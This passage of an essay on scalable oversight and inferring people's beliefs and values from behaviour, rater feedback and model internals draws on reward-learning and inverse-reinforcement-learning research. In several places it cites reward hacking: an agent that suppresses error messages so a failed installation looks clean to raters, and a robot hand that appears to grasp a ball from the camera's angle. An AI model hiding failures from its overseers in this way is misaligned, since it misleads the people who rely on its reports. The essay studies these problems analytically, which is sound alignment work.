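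The proof assumes a rater who makes only random errors in acting on her beliefs and values. But human raters do make mistakes of the kind the proof describes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding the ball.

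Giving the reward model more information doesn't help. Even if its input included every command the agent issued, including the one that suppresses errors, it would still learn to score a hidden failure above a visible one, because the raters' choices imply that ranking. Training it on more comparisons would only increase its confidence in that ranking.

### Modelling what the rater believes

If we knew what the rater believed, we could credit her approval to what she thought had happened. If she mistook a hand held in front of a ball for a hand grasping it, we would count her approval as approval of grasping. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where the ordinary method had failed, and the agent found the best policy in three of them, once by luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not errors were suppressed. We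 can therefore learn only the average value of those two outcomes from the rater's feedback, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

People don't usually hold probabilities for every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré describe a rater's beliefs in terms of features. Their belief model has four parts:

- a set of features ω that matter to the rater
- λ(ξ, ω), the extent to which an outcome ξ really has the feature
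- ε(o, ω), the extent to which she believes the feature is present when she observes o
- V, the set of values that she might place on the features

If R(ω) is the value that a person giving feedback places on feature ω, an outcome ξ is really worth G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω)·R(ω) to her, but her feedback is F(o) = Σ ε(o, ω)·R(ω). For simplicity, this setup assumes that she reports F(o) as a number instead of making comparisons.

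In one of their examples, a rater evaluates pieces of code, and four features matter to her. Suppose her feedback is as follows.

| Code | Vulnerability she sees | Syntax errors she sees | Simplicity she sees | Validity she sees | Her feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

D implies that validity is worth 4 to her, A that a syntax error is worth −2, and B that simplicity is worth 1. C fits these values but adds nothing. D also contains a security vulnerability, but she missed it, so her ratings don't reflect how she values vulnerabilities. Any value for them fits her feedback equally well, even a positive one, so a system that inferred her values from these four ratings might conclude that she likes vulnerabilities.

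Suppose she also rates E, valid code with a vulnerability that she notices, at −6. A vulnerability must then be worth −10 to her, so by her own standards D is worth 4 − 10 = −6, even though she rated it 4. An ordinary reward model trained on her ratings would learn 4 for D.

In general, let R′ be any change to her values that V allows and that leaves all her feedback the same, so that Σ ε(o, ω)·R′(ω) = 0 for every o. Such a change alters the real worth of an outcome ξ by Σ λ(ξ, ω)·R′(ω), and these differences make up the remaining ambiguity in G. The ambiguity vanishes exactly when no such change alters the worth of any possible outcome, and Lang and Forré then call the belief model complete. The model is complete if the real features of every possible outcome can be written as a weighted sum of features she believed she saw. This condition holds for the code when E is included, because subtracting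 what she saw in D from what she saw in E leaves only a vulnerability.

Limiting V can also remove ambiguity. In another example, a child called Alice rates stories, and her ratings of four stories are enough to find how much she values each of four features. If we know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, three ratings are enough. This assumption serves the same purpose as Lewis's principles of humanity.

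The method depends on knowing the belief model, which can't be determined from feedback alone. Lang and Forré point out that a trivial belief model with a single feature, "goodness", fits any feedback and any real values. They tentatively propose building a belief model from the internal features of a large pretrained network. The network wouldn't have to match the rater's concepts, as long as it could reproduce both her feedback and the real worth of outcomes for any values she might have. They haven't tested the proposal on real raters.

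More preference comparisons can't make up for a wrong model of hidden facts. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) analyse a system that has to infer hidden facts, which might include a user's goals, before it can learn a reward. Their upper bound on its error includes one part that shrinks as comparisons accumulate and another that depends on how well the system models the hidden facts. However, the beliefs in their analysis are the system's, not the rater's.

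### Does the score use a concept learned from text?

A reward model built on a language model might already have a state that refers to honesty, because the language model was trained on what people wrote about honesty, but the reward model's score might not use that state. Suppose again that raters can't check medical answers and 73% of them choose the confident one, this time whether or not it is correct. If the model has one state for correctness and another for confidence, training favours a weight of 1 on confidence and 0 on correctness. A probe would detect from the model's states which answer is correct, but the score would not depend on correctness.

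If raters can check some of the answers, a reward model can better predict their choices by using correctness in its score. A simple model might then use correctness for every answer, and so score the unchecked ones better than the raters did. But a more flexible model could predict the raters' choices more accurately by learning which answers they can check and using correctness only for those. So training doesn't guarantee that a concept of value learned from text will keep its influence over the score.

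Reward models' scores partly reflect the text that their underlying language models learned from. Christian and colleagues (2026), who found that one reward model favoured "Love" and another "Freedom", traced the difference to the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to words before preference training. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on different language models and controlled the source and amount of preference data. But a language model may give "Love" a high probability because of what it has learned about human values, or just because people often write the word in similar contexts. The higher scores for common words suggest that at least some of the influence comes from how familiar a word is.

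### When is a high score a mistake?

The robot that moves its spoon behind the patient's head gets a high score for something no rater would approve of, so the score is wrong whether it represents what raters value or what they approve of. But the hidden installation failure's score of −3 exactly matches how bad things look to a rater reading a log that doesn't show the failure. That score is correct if it represents how things look to her, and wrong only if it represents what she values.

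When a reward model's score predicts a rater's choices but doesn't match what the rater values, training on comparisons gives no reason to call the score a mistake. If a state's function is whatever training selected it for, the score performs its function, since any other score would predict the rater's choices less well. Developers may intend the score to measure value, but their intention alone doesn't give the model a representation of value, any more than a company's choice to use the score for filtering would.

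Facts about the mechanism could give a better reason. Suppose the score normally falls when the model detects a failed installation, even if raters wouldn't notice the failure, but in this case suppressing the error message hid the failure from both the model and the rater. We could then reasonably say that the score misrepresents what the rater values. If the model detects the failure but still gives a high score because the log looks clean, the score is about how things look to raters.

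A score of that kind could still refer to a mental state. A rater's judgment of how good an answer seems depends on her beliefs and values, and it differs from her click. Her careless clicks tend to cancel out over many comparisons, as Ana's absent-minded actions did, but the effect of her instructions doesn't. If the developer tells every rater to prefer cautious answers, the score will rise with caution, even if all of them privately think the cautious answers are worse.

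## What further evidence would show that a representation refers to a mental state?

Ana's morning choices so far don't show whether she likes tea better (Reading A), likes both drinks equally but is surer of finding the tea (Reading B), or likes coffee better and chooses against her own preference (Reading C). A probe and an intervention also don't show whether a state in a model of her refers to her belief, her desire or her tendency to go left. Researchers could collect better evidence on both questions, but each kind of evidence depends on its own assumption.

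### Opening the cupboards

Suppose we open both doors, so that Ana can see tea on the left and coffee on the right. Then p and q are both 1, and what she expected to find no longer matters. The table gives the chance that she goes left in this trial and in some variations on it.

| Reading | Doors closed | Both drinks in view | In view, sides swapped | Tea on the left in view, right visibly empty |
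|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: likes tea better | 73% | 88% | 12% | 98% |
| B: likes both equally, surer of the tea | 73% | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| C: likes coffee better, chooses against her preference | 73% | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| A completely reversed: dislikes both drinks, tea more, and tends to choose what she dislikes | 73% | 88% | 12% | 98% |
| Habit: goes left whatever is there | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

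If Ana goes left on 18 of 20 mornings with both drinks in view, and her choices are independent of one another, the result favours A over B by

(0.88¹⁸ × 0.12²) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 1,500 to 1.

The same 18 choices of the left cupboard favour A over a plain habit by only about 6 to 1. Swapping the drinks between the cupboards on half the mornings helps tell the two apart, because somebody who wants tea will follow it to the right, while somebody acting from habit will keep going left.

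Emptying the right-hand cupboard separates A from C, which no trial with both drinks in view can do. Three lefts in a row would then favour A by about 560 to 1. But this works only because we have assumed that Ana would rather have a drink than nothing. That is safe to assume about someone who goes to the cupboard every morning, but it is still an assumption about what people want, like Lewis's principles of humanity. Without that assumption, the complete reversal of A is still possible, and her choices could rule it out only if we assumed that she tends to choose what she values more.

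Choices can also measure Ana's beliefs if we know enough about what she wants. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two treatments. The point at which the agent switches from one to the other reveals its own estimates of what the treatments do. We could close the doors again and offer Ana either the left-hand cupboard or a machine that dispenses tea with a chance α printed on the front. However much she likes tea, she should choose each equally often when α equals her own p, which is 0.5 on Reading A and 0.75 on Reading B. This assumes that she believes the printed number and that tea from the machine is worth as much to her as tea from the cupboard. We need the second assumption only for one cup of tea, whereas Savage had to make it for every possible prize.

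### A second environment

When people choose in sequences, it is harder to tell whether they value an action for itself or for what it leads to. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows why observing someone in one environment isn't enough to tell. If a person has two options in each of ten situations, her behaviour supplies only 10 of the 20 numbers needed to determine her rewards. If her choices follow the standard formula for random errors, then for any long-run values we assign to the ten situations, exactly one reward function gives those values and produces her behaviour.

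Now suppose we also observe her in an environment where her actions have different effects. If her rewards are the same in both, then for every situation s and action a,

λ log π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − β Σ p₁(s′ | s, a)·V₁(s′) = λ log π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − β Σ p₂(s′ | s, a)·V₂(s′),

where λ measures how random her choices are and the subscripts mark the two environments. Each side equals her reward r(s, a). That gives 20 equations in 20 unknowns, the values of the ten situations in each environment. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough, the equations determine her rewards up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "enough" into a condition that anyone can check. With n situations, exactly 2n − 1 of the equations must be independent, which here means 19.

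*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an experimenter who can design the environments needs only a small number of well-chosen ones to identify the rewards. If the experimenter can offer only certain kinds of environment, a good approach is to pick, each time, the one that will reveal most about the rewards.

These theorems remove the ambiguity about whether Ana likes pouring tea or drinking it, but they assume her planner is known. The observer has to know λ, β and what each action leads to, and has to assume that Ana also knows what her actions lead to. Ana also has to want the same things in both environments, which is doubtful if people partly form their preferences when they choose. Cao and colleagues also warn that the two environments may only narrowly satisfy the condition, in which case small errors in measuring her behaviour can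 become large errors in the rewards inferred from it.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that if part of the situation develops entirely on its own, as the weather does, no number of environments will determine the rewards, even up to a constant. If we add 5 to Ana's reward for every sunny day, she makes exactly the same choices, because the sun shines just as often whatever she does. Her choices therefore can't show whether she likes sunshine. We could offer her a flight to somewhere sunny, which would give her some control over the weather she gets. But many people care about the survival of the tiger and a war in a distant country, and most can do nothing noticeable about either, so we would have to ask them about values like these.

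Successful prediction in a new environment is also weaker evidence than it seems. Rolland and colleagues describe conditions under which reward functions that fit a person's behaviour in two environments yield the best policy for a third, even though many different reward functions fit. Rawat and Rust cite similar results from economics, where some predictions about a new policy are the same for every reward function that fits the data. So a model could predict Ana's behaviour perfectly in a new kitchen and still be wrong about what she wants.

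### Reports, response times and brain activity

What people say about their own mental states can distinguish between readings that fit all the choices they could make. For example, Karla's choices fit both the pessimistic and the fearful reading of her, but we could ask her how likely she thinks dismissal is. Similarly, if developers asked raters what they thought an AI system had done, the answers would supply part of the belief model that Lang and Forré need to recover values from feedback.

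It is hard to know whether somebody acts on the belief she reports. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), a paper about language models, proves a result that lets us test this without knowing what the speaker wants. If she acts on the probability she reports, then among occasions when she gives the same report, her action shouldn't depend on the truth. Suppose Ana says on 200 mornings that she is 75% sure the tea is on the left. She goes left on 80% of the mornings when it is there and on 60% of the mornings when it isn't. She must be acting on something that her report leaves out, perhaps a faint smell of tea. Fixed desires wouldn't explain the difference, and neither would carelessness that depends only on how good each option seems to her.

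Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. A woman who said "90%" whenever she was 75% sure would pass, because her reports would still distinguish the same mornings. So would someone who ignored her beliefs and tossed a coin. A report is also behaviour, and to use it we have to interpret the person's words and assume she is sincere.

Response times help with a different problem. Suppose Ana takes the tea on 88% of mornings with both drinks in view. She may like tea slightly better on those mornings but crave coffee intensely on the rest, so that coffee is worth more to her on average. Choices alone can't exclude this unless we assume something about how her tastes vary. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, prove that response times can exclude it, provided that people choose faster the further apart two options are in value to them. If Ana's cravings for coffee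 were intense, she would choose coffee very quickly. Let F_tea(t) be the share of her tea choices that take at most t seconds, F_coffee(t) the same share for coffee, and c the chance that she chooses tea. If

F_coffee(t) ≤ [c / (1 − c)] · F_tea(t)

for every t, then tea is worth at least as much to her on average as coffee, however her tastes vary. With c at 88%, the factor is about 7.4. So if 10% of her tea choices take less than a second, up to 74% of her coffee choices can be that fast without casting doubt on her preference for tea.

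Psychologists have found that people answer faster when the difference is larger, both when judging which of two numbers is bigger and when picking a favourite colour. But the method assumes that Ana takes whichever drink is worth more to her that morning. The method can't exclude the complete reversal of Reading A, because reversing every value leaves the size of every difference unchanged.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times to teach a reward model how strong each preference is. Since some raters are faster than others, the method compares times only within groups, such as one rater's answers. On artificial data with simulated response times, it matched the ordinary method using 61–83% of the data, and a control with shuffled times confirmed that the gain came from the timing. With real raters, response times could show whether a rater has a mild preference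 and answers carefully or a strong one and answers carelessly. They wouldn't separate what the rater believes about an answer from what she wants.

Brain data could in principle show what leads up to a choice, including which of Ana's two reasons for going left moved her today. But researchers first have to learn what a pattern of brain activity stands for, and for that they need occasions when they already know what Ana believes. They could create such occasions by flipping a coin each morning to decide whether a housemate tells her the tea is on the left or the right. A pattern that depends on the coin flip and then influences where she goes would be a good candidate for her belief. It might still be her memory of the word "left", so on some mornings the housemate should show her a photograph of the cupboard instead. The researchers would still need a little charity, because they would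 be assuming that she believes what the housemate tells her.

A scan would also miss a belief that Ana isn't using at the time. Chalmers separates occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which people keep even while asleep. He suggests that a neural network's activity would encode the occurrent attitudes and its weights the dispositional ones.

### Training on known rewards

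If researchers know what people want in some cases, they can also use those cases to interpret behaviour in others. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) do this without assuming any planner. They train a network on many tasks, each with recordings of behaviour and examples of how much reward different situations bring. One part of the network condenses the recordings into a summary of the task, and another uses that summary to estimate the reward in a given situation. After training, the network estimates rewards for new tasks from behaviour alone.

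They tested the method on simulated robot arms, usually with 1,280 training tasks. Some demonstrators always reached for the mirror image of the goal, which is roughly as perverse as Reading C. The network performed much better with consistent errors like this than with very random behaviour, because the goal can still be inferred from a consistent error. In a harder task, a robot had to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but the demonstrators only gestured towards the goal and never touched the object. Robots trained on the inferred rewards moved the object 82% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90% for robots trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

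This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, since the known rewards supply the information that behaviour lacks. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the inferred reward approaches an average of the rewards that might explain the behaviour, weighted by their probability. Suppose that in the training data, 99 of every 100 people who behave like Ana value tea at 4, and the other one values it at −4 but always chooses what she dislikes. The network will estimate Ana's value for tea as 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 4 = 3.92. The reversed reading gets little weight because such people are rare in the training data, so somebody must already have found out what the people in that data want.

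The proof also requires that new behaviour come from the same distribution as the training behaviour. The demonstrators in the robot experiments were all scripts whose goals the researchers had set. Researchers could set goals for people too, for example by paying them to fetch a blue cup. But someone who works efficiently when paid may put off things she wants for herself, and a network trained on paid errands would infer her desires incorrectly. To label behaviour with people's own desires, researchers would need reports or other independent evidence. Schwarzer and colleagues list feedback and facial expressions among the possible sources, and treat the problem as open.

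A network trained this way doesn't learn from behaviour alone. Its training error depends on the reward itself, so training corrects mistakes about what the person wants, which training a cloning policy needn't do. Theories that derive a state's function from training therefore give more reason to think that the network's summary refers to what the person wants.

### Changing a state in the model

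Suppose a cloning policy also receives a record of whether the doors were open each morning and what Ana could see, and that its predictions fit Reading B. A probe finds a state that seems to represent her expectations, p = 0.75 and q = 0.25, and we change it to p = 0.25 and q = 0.75. If the state represents her belief, the log-odds of left with the doors closed become 2 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.75 = −1, so the predicted probability of left falls from 73% to 27%. With the doors open, it should stay at 50%, because she can see both drinks. If the state represents only a tendency to go left, changing it would affect both predictions. For example, if the change lowers the log-odds by 2, the probability falls to 27% with the doors closed and to 12% with them open.

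| Change to the model | Left, doors closed | Left, both drinks in view | Left, in view with sides swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Belief: p from 0.75 to 0.25, q from 0.25 to 0.75 | 27% | 50% | 50% |
| Desire: value of tea from 2 to 0 | 38% | 12% | 88% |
| Tendency: log-odds of left lowered by 2 | 27% | 12% | 12% |

The last column distinguishes desire from tendency. If Ana no longer wants tea, she should go left when the coffee is moved there, whereas a weaker tendency to go left makes her avoid the left whatever is there.

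We have to alter what Ana expected before the model processes what she sees, so that seeing the drinks can correct her expectation. If we alter the state afterwards, the model will treat her as doubting what she sees. Its prediction would then fall to 27% with the doors open too, and we would mistake a real representation of belief for a tendency.

A state that represented a habit Ana has only when the doors are closed would also pass this test. Researchers can rule that out by checking which other predictions change when they alter the state. Someone who has come to doubt that there is tea in the left cupboard is more likely to buy some on the way home, and if a guest asks for tea, she may suggest looking elsewhere. If the log covers shopping and guests, altering a state that represents Ana's belief should change those predictions too, while altering one that represents a habit of opening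 the left-hand door should not. The state could still represent the model's own belief, like the kitchen robot's, so researchers also need mornings when the model has information that Ana lacks.

A model could pass these tests and still be wrong about Ana. If she took the tea on 18 of 20 mornings with the doors open, Reading B is almost certainly false, and p is probably nearer 0.5 than 0.75. The model would then have a state that represents her belief incorrectly. That error would support the claim that the state refers to her belief, because a state that only tracked how often she goes left with the doors closed would not be mistaken.

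### Agents with planted beliefs and desires

These tests may sometimes give the wrong answer. We can't find out how often by studying Ana, because nobody can look up what she believes, but we can with artificial agents. An experimenter could program three agents with the numbers from Readings A, B and C, one reading each, and a fourth that goes left 73% of the time and has no beliefs or desires. She would train a network on each agent's record and have colleagues test the networks without knowing which is which. If they report a belief in the network trained on the fourth agent, that is a false positive. Rabinowitz and colleagues' grid-world experiment already has much of what this trial needs, but researchers would also have to alter the observer's internal states.

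Planted agents would also show what kind of record a network needs. *Math for AI safety* describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent needs a model of which mechanism does what if it is to keep succeeding when the mechanisms around it change. If something similar is true of networks that predict, a network is more likely to represent beliefs and desires separately when the experimenter changes the agent's beliefs on some days and its desires on others. Training on closed doors alone does not require a network to separate them.

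Language models are a harder case because nobody plants beliefs in them. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies 200 runs of the model gpt-oss-20b through a grid world where the researchers knew the best moves exactly. The preferences they fitted to its choices predicted 29.2% of its new moves when it had to act at once and 45.2% when it reasoned first. In three cases given as illustrations, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way. We can't tell from the grid's layout whether the model failed to act on what it believed or whether its report didn't express the belief behind the move.

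Planted agents can't settle everything about people either. Suppose we program one agent with pessimistic Karla's probabilities and utilities, and another with fearful Karla's. The two agents make the same choices, so networks trained on their records could be identical, like those trained on Ana and her coffee-drinking twin. If they were, no test on the networks could reveal which agent each had learned from. Success with planted agents also transfers to people only if people resemble them. These agents store p as a number, but Ana may have nothing in her head that corresponds to it.

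### What the schools would still dispute

Suppose every test has succeeded. Ana follows the tea from side to side, and her reports and response times agree with her choices. The model has a state that corresponds to what she thinks, even when she is wrong or absent-minded, and changing that state has the expected effects.

Quine would accept the results about what Ana is disposed to do and say, but would still deny that her words have a single right translation. Dennett would be content to call the state a representation of her belief for as long as doing so helped with prediction. Davidson might object to matching a single state to a single belief, because his interpreter assigns beliefs together, with each depending on the others.

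Lewis would want to know more about other people, because tests on Ana alone, however many, can't show what role her inner states typically play in human beings. Studying the brains of many people could settle this dispute, at least in principle.

The complete reversal of Reading A also divides philosophers. Its defender must reverse something else to accommodate each new kind of evidence. If Ana really dislikes tea, she must also say that she likes it, smile when she drinks it and miss it when it runs out. Her "dislike" then has all the typical causes and effects of liking. Lewis would say that it is liking, and that the reversal has only swapped the names. Someone who thinks that liking consists in a pleasant feeling can still insist that the feeling might be absent, and no test described here would refute that.

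Theorists of reference would have separate disagreements about the model. A strict follower of Dretske could still say that the state represents patterns in the log, and a follower of Millikan that it represents Ana's next movement. Tests after training give neither a reason to change their mind, although training on reports or known rewards might. Shea's theory would be easier to satisfy, because the tests are evidence that Ana's belief explains the model's success. A follower of Putnam would still want to know whose behaviour the model learned from.

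Chalmers mentions Patricia and Paul Churchland's view that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms from folk psychology, and he allows that a science of AI systems may need to refine or replace them. A science of people might need to do the same. If so, the model's state might refer to something real in Ana that does only part of what we expect of a belief, and calling it her belief would be roughly right at best.
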